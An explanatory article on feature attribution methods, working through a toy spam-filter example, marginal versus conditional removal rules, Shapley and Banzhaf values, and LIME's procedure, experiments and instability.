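# Feature attribution: LIME, Shapley values and tracing language model outputs to their context

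## What a feature attribution says about a model's output

Feature attribution methods score each part of a machine learning model's input by its influence on one of the model's outputs. A bank might run such a method on a rejected loan application and get one score for the applicant's income, another for existing debts, and one for each of the other entries. A radiologist might get a map of the regions of a scan that raised the predicted probability of a tumour. The methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make trained models open to human inspection. People use them mostly when a model is too large to read, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

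### Model, feature, score

Feature attribution treats a model as a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). Many attribution methods only run f on chosen inputs, without using its internals.

A feature is a part of the input that can receive a score, and the analyst decides what counts as one. For a table of loan applicants, the columns are the natural choice. For photographs, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists single pixels, square patches, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, the outlines of whole objects, and qualities such as "furry". In text, the features are usually words or the word fragments that language models work with. Smaller features locate an influence more exactly, but there are more scores to compute and read.

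The analyst also needs a single number to explain, and many models return several. An image classifier, for example, gives a probability for every class. The number the analyst picks is called the explained score. Besides probabilities, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which fits 26 methods into one framework, counts the log-odds of a class and the model's error against the true answer as scores in use. The choice can change the sign of a feature's score. Suppose a spam filter gives a genuine invitation a high spam probability, partly because of the word "free". That word gets a positive score if the analyst explains the probability, and a negative one if the analyst explains the filter's accuracy on this message.

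A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, for one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this a narrow problem and distinguishes it from causal analysis and from explanation in general, which can also consist of rules or similar past cases. A high score for "free" describes the filter's behavior and doesn't establish whether the word has anything to do with what makes a message spam.

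Such an attribution is local, meaning that it concerns one prediction, for example the refusal of one applicant's loan. A global importance score instead describes the model on average, for instance by measuring how much its error over a whole dataset grows when a feature is missing.

Researchers also trace outputs to sources other than the input, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains. Data attribution scores training examples for their influence on what the model later does. Component attribution scores the neurons, layers or other internal parts of the network.

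### A spam filter with three words

Later sections return to this invented example. A spam filter scores a message with three words that matter: "free" (F), "prize" (P) and "meeting" (M). The explained score is the probability of spam. For any set S of these words, the value function v(S) is the explained score when only the words in S are present. With three features, v has 2³ = 8 values.

| Words present (S) | Spam probability v(S) |
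|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| F | 0.30 |
| P | 0.30 |
| M | 0.05 |
| F, P | 0.90 |
| F, M | 0.20 |
| P, M | 0.20 |
| F, P, M | 0.80 |

There are several competing methods for getting a filter to score a message with a word missing, but for now we take the eight values as given. The probability rises from 0.10 for the empty message to 0.80 for the full one. How much of that 0.70 increase is due to each word?

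One could start from the empty message and add each word alone. "Free" and "prize" each get 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and "meeting" gets −0.05. The scores add up to 0.35, half of the 0.70 they should account for.

We can also remove each word in turn from the full message. A feature's leave-one-out score is the drop in the explained score when only that feature is removed from the full input. Removing "free" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, so the word gets 0.60. "Prize" also gets 0.60, and "meeting" gets 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The total is now 1.10, which is too high.

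The problem is how "free" and "prize" act together. Each word alone raises the probability by 0.20, so if their effects were independent, the pair would raise it by 0.40. Instead, the pair raises it by 0.80. The additional 0.40 is an interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Adding each word on its own to an empty message misses the interaction. Leave-one-out counts it twice, once for each word, because removing either word removes the whole interaction.

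The interaction between the two words remains when the output is measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The empty message has log-odds of −2.20. Each word alone raises this by 1.35, but both together raise it by 4.39, which is more than the sum of 2.70.

Adding the words one at a time does produce changes in the output that sum to the correct total. In the order "free", "prize", "meeting", the changes are 0.20, 0.60 and −0.10, which sum to 0.70. But if "prize" is added first and "free" second, "prize" gets 0.20 and "free" gets 0.60, and the filter provides no basis for choosing between the two orders.

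Swapping "free" and "prize" changes no value in the table, so fairness is a good reason to give them equal scores. If "meeting" gets −0.10, its leave-one-out score, "free" and "prize" get 0.40 each. If it gets −0.05, its effect when alone, they get 0.375 each. Both divisions add up to 0.70, so an analyst would need another principle to choose between them.

Even a division that everyone accepted would leave out how the features act together. A reader who saw only the scores 0.40, 0.40 and −0.10 would expect deleting "free" from the full message to lower the probability to 0.40, but it falls to 0.20. A different filter, in which each word always contributes a fixed amount, could have the same scores and would behave as the reader expected. Reporting 0.20 for each of the two words that scored 0.40, and a separate 0.40 for the pair, describes the original filter better. But this is no longer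 one number per feature, and the number of possible pairs and larger groups grows very quickly with the number of features.

### Three families of methods

The most direct methods remove features and measure how the output changes. Occlusion, an early method for images, covers one region of a picture at a time with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. With d features this takes d runs of the model besides the original one, but removing one feature at a time shows little about which features depend on each other. Other methods remove features in many combinations and then combine the results. The best known do this with a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Covert and colleagues note that an exact Shapley calculation without simplifying assumptions needs all 2^d subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 features. In practice, the methods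 therefore use a sample of the subsets.

A second family of methods fits a simple model to the results of such removals. The analyst runs the original model on a batch of altered inputs, records which features each one kept, and fits a linear formula that uses this record to predict the score being explained. The coefficients of this formula, called a surrogate model, are the attribution scores. LIME, from 2016, is the standard example. In the spam table, no linear formula can match all eight values, because "free" adds 0.20 to the empty message and 0.60 to one that already contains "prize", while a linear formula must add the same amount in both cases. The analyst therefore must choose which altered inputs the formula should fit best.

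Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes by a very small amount, rather than removing features. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a single pixel whose red value goes from 232 to 233, after which the score for "cat" drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. Gradient methods are attractive mainly because they are fast. One run forward and one run backward through a neural network give the rate of change for every pixel, whereas testing the pixels one by one would be slow. However, the rate of change at one point may not predict what happens when a whole feature disappears. Gradients also don't work for a spam filter that only registers whether a word is present, because its input can't change by a small amount. Language models avoid the second problem because they turn each piece of text into a list of numbers before they process it, and gradients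 can be computed for those numbers.

Even in a linear model, a feature's gradient and its contribution are different quantities. If a model adds 3 times the number of late payments to a risk score, the gradient is 3 for every customer, but the term adds 0 to the score of a customer with no late payments. Mucsányi and colleagues would accept either number as an attribution, the 3 as the effect of a small change and the 0 as the net contribution.

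The families overlap. LIME relies on removals as much as occlusion does, and Zhang and colleagues describe a result that eight well-known methods from all three families approximate the model near one input, differing only in how they define "near" and how they measure the approximation's error. Those differences can change the attributions. In a sentiment-analysis example reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the average rank correlation between the methods' scores for one sentence was 0.01, so their rankings of the words were almost unrelated. One sentence can't show how often this happens, but the example is consistent with Sarpong and Commey's main claim that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a score means little without them.

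### What a language model computes

All of this applies to a language model once the analyst has chosen the features and the score to explain. Both choices depend on how the model processes text.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand", which may each be a token under one common scheme. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually roughly 10,000 to 100,000 of them according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

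Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the vocabulary holds only "Monday", "Tuesday" and "fire", with logits 5, 2 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. To write an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

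In work on attribution, "logit" can also mean the log-odds of a probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), as computed above for the spam filter. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the probability of a whole answer, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1 and a linear formula can easily give values outside that range.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the answer up to that point. The product of many probabilities soon becomes tiny, so researchers usually add their logarithms instead. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is −1.02 (in natural logarithms). If deleting a paragraph from the prompt lowers only the second token's probability, from 0.5 to 0.05, the log-probability of the same answer falls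 to −3.32. This drop of 2.30 means that the model has become ten times less likely to produce that answer.

In this calculation, the analyst keeps the wording of the original answer fixed, feeds it to the model after the shortened prompt, and reads off the probabilities. This takes a single run because the model computes the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a given text at once, whereas writing a new answer takes one step per token. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) relies on this single-run computation.

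A high log-probability indicates that the text is typical of what the model would write in that place, but the text can still be false, because a common error can be typical too. An attribution that explains the log-probability is therefore about what made the model likely to give an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

A prompt usually contains more than a question. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) counts retrieved documents, worked examples and earlier turns of a conversation as context. Retrieved documents are texts that a search program finds in a collection, such as a company's files or the web, and adds to the prompt for the model to use. All this material must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that the model can process at once. The window is 4,096 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version of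 Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 (*Large Language Models*, 2026), and later models accept far more. Single tokens make poor features in a long prompt because there are thousands of them and few mean much alone. An attribution method can instead use whole sentences or documents as features, and the score it explains is the log-probability of the answer.

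## What it means to remove a feature

The spam table lists a probability for every set of words, including the empty set. Few models can produce such a table directly. A loan model with twelve input columns, for example, requires twelve numbers. To find out what it predicts "without income", an analyst must choose what to enter in place of the income, and the scores depend on that choice.

Covert and colleagues define a removal-based method by three choices: the removal rule, which sets what happens to the features outside S; the explained score; and the summary rule, which turns the many values v(S) into one score per feature. Any removal rule can be combined with any explained score and any summary rule, and they built more than 60 new methods by recombining the parts of published ones. Methods that look unrelated may share most of their parts. For example, occlusion and the image version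 of LIME both replace image regions with fixed values and both explain the prediction, so they differ only in the summary rule.

### Deletion, zeros and baselines

Deletion works when a model accepts inputs of different lengths, as language models do. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a sentence that a sentiment model can still score.

A model for tables can't take a row with a column missing, so deleting a column means training a new model without it. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) did this for a table with ten yes/no entries about drug use, which they used to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They needed 1,024 models, one for each subset of the features. That is feasible for a small table, but not for a network that takes weeks to train. A retrained model may also use the remaining features differently. For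 example, a loan model trained without incomes may learn to rely on job titles instead. Its predictions then show how much income adds to the other data, not how the bank's own model uses income.

The easiest way to simulate deleting features is to set them to zero, but what a zero means depends on the column. Setting missed payments to zero gives a loan applicant a perfect record, while setting income to zero gives the lender a reason to refuse the loan. For text, the usual method is to replace the removed word with a special token called a mask.

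Replacing an absent feature with zero is one case of using a fixed baseline, where the analyst picks a reference value for each feature, such as grey for a pixel or the column average for a loan applicant, and inserts it whenever the feature is absent. A feature that already has its baseline value then gets a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. For example, if the baseline is the average income, an applicant with exactly that income gets a score of zero for income. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider this score reasonable when the goal is to explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, since an average value doesn't help explain the difference.

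Some replacements leave part of the feature in place. Covert and colleagues require that v(S) stay the same whatever values the removed features had. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test, because a large object such as a mountain remains visible through the blur.

### Averaging over many replacements

Any single replacement value is somewhat arbitrary, so many methods try a range of values and average the results. Let R be the set of removed features, x_S the actual values of the features that stay, and E an average over the data. The marginal rule draws the removed features from the data without regard to the features that stay:

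v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

In practice, the analyst takes, say, 100 rows from the training data, overwrites the columns in S with the applicant's values, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. Each row's values for the removed features come from the same customer, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the applicant's values.

The conditional rule averages only over cases that share the values of the features that stay:

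v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a bank has four customers. Two are aged 19 and have worked for 0 and 2 years, and two are aged 50 and have worked for 28 and 30 years. The bank's model does not use age and predicts a default risk of 0.50 minus 0.01 for each year in work. To explain the prediction for one of the 19-year-olds, we keep the age and remove the years in work. The marginal rule averages over all four customers, who have worked for 15 years on average, so v(age) = 0.35. The conditional rule averages over the two 19-year-olds, who have worked for 1 year on average, so v(age) = 0.49. The average prediction for all customers is 0.35, so adding the age changes nothing under the marginal rule and raises the predicted risk by 0.14 under the conditional rule.

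Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent, which real columns seldom are. The marginal calculation above ran the model on a 19-year-old with 30 years in work. The conditional rule avoids such impossible combinations, but it is much harder to compute. With many columns, or with columns such as income that take many values, no two customers match exactly, so the analyst has to estimate which values are likely. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed several statistical ways to do this, and Frye and colleagues trained neural networks to do it. Analysts who estimate these values differently can get different scores even if they both use the conditional rule.

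### Credit for a column the model never reads

The dispute between the two rules is easiest to see in an example from Janzing and colleagues, to which we add names. A loan model has two yes/no inputs, "employed" and "has a payslip". In the data, the two always agree, and half the applicants have both. The model outputs 1 for an employed applicant and 0 for anyone else, and it ignores the payslip. For an applicant who has both, the value functions are:

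| Features kept | v(S), marginal rule | v(S), conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| employed | 1 | 1 |
| payslip | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, the payslip never changes the output, so it gets a score of 0 and "employed" gets the whole increase of 0.5. Under the conditional rule, the payslip alone raises the output to 1, because everyone with a payslip has a job. It adds nothing once "employed" is known. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, so each feature gets 0.25.

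Janzing and colleagues regard the payslip's 0.25 as an error. They distinguish the applicant's real circumstances from the numbers typed into the program. Jobs and payslips go together in the world, but a clerk can type in any combination. The typed numbers cause the output, so to measure the effect of one of them, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, unaffected by the change. The average output after this intervention is exactly what the marginal formula gives. Whether jobs cause payslips or the reverse doesn't matter here, because the argument concerns only the program's inputs and output.

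Aas and colleagues instead treat v(S) as a prediction of the model's output by someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who has seen the applicant's payslip knows that the model will output 1, so the marginal value of 0.5 is a poor guess. Covert and colleagues similarly argue that only the conditional rule is consistent with the axioms of probability. These arguments are sound if v(S) describes what the features reveal about the output, but they don't affect Janzing's point, which is about what the program does with each number.

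Frye and colleagues make a stronger argument against the marginal rule. A model that uses only the payslip would give every real applicant the same result as the original model, yet the marginal rule would give it the opposite scores. The conditional rule gives the same scores to any two models that give the same outputs on all real data. This matters when someone wants to hide what a model depends on. If other columns together reveal an applicant's sex, a developer can replace the sex column with a reconstruction from them. The decisions stay the same, but the marginal score for sex drops to zero.

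Frye and colleagues tested this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, while the two networks had similar conditional scores for sex. An auditor relying on marginal scores would have missed the problem. But a conditional score for sex isn't proof of discrimination. If men and women in the data work different hours, sex would receive some credit in any model that uses working hours.

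In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, the conditional scores gave it credit anyway, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. The scores of those other inputs went down, although the model had not changed. Conditional scores therefore depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues suggest that the scores could help detect a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive feature, but add that checking correlations could find it too.

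### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right rule depends on the purpose, and they give one example for each side.

Their case for the marginal rule concerns applicants who want to know what to change after a bank refuses them a loan. They trained a linear model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and then set up to ten of them to the average value, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to the average lowers the predicted log-odds by exactly that amount. The example does show that credit for a column the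 model doesn't use is useless to these applicants, because changing that column won't change the decision.

One experiment tested the conditional rule on a problem from biology, where researchers often train a model only to learn which genes matter. The data were measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a drug response simulated from 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. A lasso, a linear model that sets most of its coefficients to zero, was then fitted to the data. When several genes rise and fall together, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, even if a dropped gene is the one that affects the response. Conditional scores spread credit to the dropped genes and recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did.

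In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes, and explained it with marginal scores. This worked about as well as explaining the lasso with conditional scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional averages took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model rather than the removal rule, at least for linear models like these.

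*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the answer depend on how the features causally influence one another. If two features go together because of a hidden common cause, changing one doesn't affect the other, and the causal scores equal the marginal ones. If the two features influence each other, the causal scores equal the conditional ones. Suppose instead that one feature causes the other, as when having a job produces payslips. If a model uses only the payslip, "employed" still gets half the credit, because getting a job changes the payslip. If a model uses only "employed", the payslip gets no credit, because printing a payslip doesn't create a job. This matches common sense, but the analyst must know the causal relations, which people often disagree about.

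The experiments on either side can't settle the matter, because each uses a definition of the correct answer that favours one rule. Janzing and colleagues, for instance, used the marginal score as the correct answer for a linear model, which is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, and counted any departure from it as an error. The marginal rule has the better case in principle for most uses of attribution, where someone wants to know what a particular model does with its inputs. Its weakness is the inputs it runs the model on.

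### Inputs the model has never met

When features depend on one another, the marginal rule can combine values that never occur together. For a handwritten digit, it keeps some pixels and fills in the rest from other digits, and the result often doesn't look like a digit. Fixed baselines have the same problem. Training does little to constrain how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data, so the scores may reflect behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

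Another version of the loan model outputs 1 for an employed applicant with a payslip and 0 for an applicant with neither, as before, but 5 for either mismatched combination. Under the marginal rule, v(employed) is the average of 1 and 5, which is 3. Adding "employed" to the empty set raises the output by 2.5, and adding it to the payslip lowers the output by 2. Both changes come almost entirely from the model's output of 5 for combinations that no real applicant has.

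Frye and colleagues found such effects in a test on artificial data with 20 features. In normal cases, all 20 took roughly the same value, and in outliers the first five took the opposite value. A model trained to detect outliers made no mistakes. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong if those five features did not receive the five highest scores. Under the marginal rule, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had little noise, and two thirds when it had the most. The conditional rule did far better, partly because the test concerns a pattern in the data, which suits that rule. But the researchers also found from the model's outputs during the marginal calculation that mixing features had created outliers, even when the features were normal.

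One defense of the marginal rule is that a model's response to strange inputs is a fact about the model, and it matters to anyone who expects such inputs. But that response is much less relevant to why an ordinary applicant got a particular decision.

Another approach is to prepare the model for altered inputs during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that an ablation should count as valid only if the model was trained on, or explicitly regularised for, inputs altered in that way. By this standard, zeros, random tokens and arbitrary masks are invalid if they were not part of the model's training. Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the standard for masks. During its training, a mask token replaces a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all of them, and the model learns to restore the originals. It therefore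 learns that a mask means there is no information at that position. A word's score is the drop in the output's logit when the mask replaces the word.

The requirement addresses a real defect, but Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, whose own model, Steerling-8B, meets it when most existing language models don't. The requirement also favors one side of the dispute over correlated features, perhaps unintentionally. Covert and colleagues point out that a classifier trained with missing inputs, under the usual loss function, learns to approximate the probability of the outcome given the remaining features, which is the conditional rule. A model trained to handle gaps will fill them from the surrounding text. If a contract gives the same delivery date twice, masking one may hardly change the output, even though the model used both.

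### Leave-one-out and feature-alone scores

Once we have a removal rule and a score to explain, we still need a summary rule. The two simplest look at one feature at a time. With D as the set of all features, they are:

leave-one-out score of i = v(D) − v(D without i)

feature-alone score of i = v({i}) − v(no features)

These are the two calculations already made for the spam table, where neither set of scores added up to the total change of 0.70.

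Several named methods are leave-one-out scores with different removal rules. Occlusion covers part of the image with a fixed grey square, while Prediction Difference Analysis averages the model's predictions over values that are likely given the neighbouring pixels. A clear patch of sky may get a high score from occlusion, because a grey square looks odd there, and a score near zero from Prediction Difference Analysis, because the likely replacements are also blue. Feature ablation, as Covert and colleagues use the term, trains a new model without the feature and compares the two models' errors over a whole dataset.

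Both summary rules can miss features that matter a great deal. Take two features, A and B, which together raise the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Features present | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the case where either feature suffices, removing A leaves the probability at 0.9 because B is still there, and the same holds for removing B. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore 0. This happens when two documents in a prompt state the same meeting date. An analyst who concluded from these scores that both documents were irrelevant, and deleted them, would see the probability drop to 0.1. The feature-alone scores are 0.8 each, which shows that the documents matter, but they add up to 1.6, twice the actual change of 0.8.

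The feature-alone scores fail when both features are needed. One document might name the manager of a project, and the other might list the phone numbers of all managers. Neither document alone is enough to answer a question about the project manager's number, so both feature-alone scores are 0, while the leave-one-out scores are 0.8 each.

The removal rule can make either of two features sufficient for an output even when the model uses only one of them. In the payslip example, the model uses only "employed". Under the conditional rule, either feature alone brings the output to 1, so removing just one from the full input changes nothing. Leave-one-out therefore gives 0 to both features, including "employed". Under the marginal rule, leave-one-out gives "employed" 0.5.

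With d features and one run of the model for each value, computing both scores takes only 2d + 2 runs. For two features, the pair of scores distinguishes the two cases, but with more features both scores can miss a feature's influence. Suppose a prompt contains four passages, A, B, C and D, and the model can find the answer from A and B together or from C and D together. Removing any single passage leaves one complete pair, and no passage is useful alone. All eight scores are therefore 0, although the four passages together raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. To detect their influence, a method has to remove several passages at once. Shapley values do this by averaging each passage's effect over every order of adding the passages, and they give each of the four 0.2.

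## Explaining one prediction with a local linear model (LIME)

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also removes several features at once, but it picks them at random and fits a linear formula, called the surrogate model, to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). More than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of its many variants.

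"Model-agnostic" means that LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works for a random forest as well as for a neural network. "Local" means that the formula only has to match the model near the input being explained. Researchers had fitted surrogate models before 2016. According to *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), LIME's main improvement was to describe inputs by on/off features that people can understand, which made surrogates usable for images and text.

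### From random removals to scores

LIME describes each altered input by a list of ones and zeros, z′, where a one means that the feature is kept. The original input x is a list of ones only. For text, the features are the distinct words, and a zero deletes the word. For images, they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, and a zero paints the patch grey or in its own average colour. The procedure is then:

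1. Draw N lists of ones and zeros at random.
2. Build the altered input z for each list, run the model on it and record the explained score f(z).
3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear formula g that predicts f(z) from z′, using at most K features, and count errors on heavily weighted inputs more.
5. Read the coefficients of g as the scores.

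Formally, LIME looks for the formula g, within a class G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term is the weighted squared error, summed over the samples:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The weights come from an exponential kernel, where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any formula with more than K nonzero coefficients and to zero otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose K features with a lasso and then fit the coefficients by weighted least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes, mostly because the network has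 to run on each sample.

For tables, LIME takes an extra step and cuts each numerical column into bands, by default at the quartiles of the training data. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the procedure in detail. If an applicant earns 28,000 and the band runs from 25,000 to 40,000, the on/off feature is "income between 25,000 and 40,000". For each sample, LIME picks a band at random for every column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the band's edges. Even a column marked "on" therefore gets a new value, drawn from the same band as the applicant's original value. Because LIME picks each column's band separately, it can produce impossible applicants, as the marginal rule does.

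### The spam table under different weights

With three words there are only eight subsets, so we can fit the formula to all of them without sampling or limiting K. We first weight all eight equally. Each word is present in four subsets and absent from four, and each of the other two words appears equally often in both groups. The word's fitted coefficient is therefore the average output with the word minus the average without it. For "free", this is 0.55 − 0.1625 = 0.3875. "Prize" gets the same coefficient, and "meeting" gets −0.0875.

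These numbers are Banzhaf values, which game theorists use to measure voting power. A feature's Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding it to each subset of the other features, with all subsets weighted equally. "Free" adds 0.20 to the empty message, 0.60 to "prize", 0.15 to "meeting" and 0.60 to both, so the average is again 0.3875. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) credits the link between Banzhaf values and unweighted linear fits to Hammer and Holzman. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) describes their result as limited to yes/no functions that never fall when a feature is added. The link also holds for the spam table, where the scores are not limited to yes or no and can fall when a feature is added.

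The three scores add up to 0.6875, slightly less than the actual increase of 0.70. The fit does not guarantee that the two match. The formula also predicts −0.075 for a message with only "meeting", which is impossible for a probability.

Now let the weight halve with each word removed. The full message has weight 1, messages with two words 1/2, those with one word 1/4, and the empty message 1/8. "Free" now gets 0.456, because most of the weight is on messages that contain "prize", where "free" has its larger effect. Halving corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2 if D is the Euclidean distance, since D² is then simply the number of words removed. A narrower kernel reduces the weights faster:

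| Weight factor per removed word | "free" | "prize" | "meeting" | Sum | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.388 | 0.388 | −0.088 | 0.688 | 0.87 |
| 1/2 | 0.456 | 0.456 | −0.094 | 0.817 | 0.91 |
| 1/10 | 0.560 | 0.560 | −0.100 | 1.019 | 0.97 |
| approaching 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | −0.100 | 1.100 | approaching 1 |

The bottom row contains the leave-one-out scores. When the kernel is very narrow, only the full message and the messages missing one word have much weight, and a linear formula can match those four outputs exactly. R², the share of the weighted variation in the output that the formula reproduces, therefore rises towards 1. An analyst who chose the width with the best fit would always get the leave-one-out scores, even though their total is the furthest from 0.70.

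The effect is more serious in the earlier example with four passages, where either of two pairs is enough for an answer. With equal weights, each passage scores 0.30, so the fit detects all four. As the kernel narrows, all four scores go to zero, like the leave-one-out scores. A more local fit describes the effect of smaller changes, but that doesn't make it more accurate about what the model used.

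*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) proves more generally that every least-squares fit under linear constraints divides the credit by some linear rule, and that every linear rule comes from such a fit. The choice of weights therefore determines the rule, and the weights used by the method KernelSHAP produce Shapley values.

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words each prediction used. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews, on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and limited each prediction to at most ten words. LIME used 15,000 samples per explanation and returned ten words, which on average included more than 90% of the words the model had used. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse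 on the decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. The experiment shows that LIME can find the relevant words when there are few of them. It didn't test whether the sizes of the scores are right, or how LIME does on a model that uses hundreds of words at once.

A second experiment tested whether explanations help people choose between two models. Both were text classifiers trained on newsgroup posts to separate Christianity from atheism. The first was right on 94.0% of the test posts, partly because of accidental patterns in the data. For example, the word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers removed many such words by hand before training the second classifier, which was right on 88.6% of the test posts. On a new set of web pages, 819 for each class, the first classifier's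 accuracy was 57.3% and the second's was 69.0%.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw explanations of six documents from each classifier, with six words per explanation, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. Each of the four settings had 100 workers and combined LIME or the greedy method with one of two ways of selecting the documents. Most workers chose correctly in every setting, and LIME with a varied selection of documents did best. The greedy explanations also worked well, so much of the benefit probably came from seeing any list of influential words, because a word like "Posting" looks suspicious whatever its exact score.

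In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, each under four minutes, the classifier did much better on the new web pages, which the workers had never seen.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier had got two of the ten wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same images with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

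| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group, so some students may have changed their answers because they saw the images and answered the same questions a second time. Still, the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the classifier's behaviour on the 60 images confirmed independently of LIME that the students were right about the snow.

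Sokol and Flach (2020) raise a different doubt in *LIMEtree*. LIME's software hides a patch by painting it in its average colour, which for snow is off-white. The painted patch still looks like snow, so the model's output may hardly change. This is a good reason to distrust a low score for snow or any other evenly coloured surface, but it is less convincing against the 2016 finding, where the snow was highlighted and the classifier was built to depend on it.

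### Different answers from different runs

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that the main cause of this instability was the proximity weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues had thought made the method fairly robust to sampling noise. Tan and colleagues ran LIME ten times, with different random seeds, on each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and compared the 20 highest-scoring patches from each run. With more than 2,000 samples and a kernel width of 0.25, the default for images, the average overlap (patches on both lists divided by patches on either) was about 0.4, which means two runs shared only about 11 of their top 20 patches.

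An image with 20 patches illustrates the reason. A typical random sample is missing about half the patches. With the Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, its weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample missing one patch has a weight of only 10⁻⁷, and only about one sample in 50,000 is missing at most one. The samples therefore contribute very little to the fit. LIME's software uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. When the weighted errors are this small, the penalty dominates and pushes all the scores towards zero. Tan and colleagues measured an R² close to zero at this width, so the formula predicted nearly the same output for every altered image.

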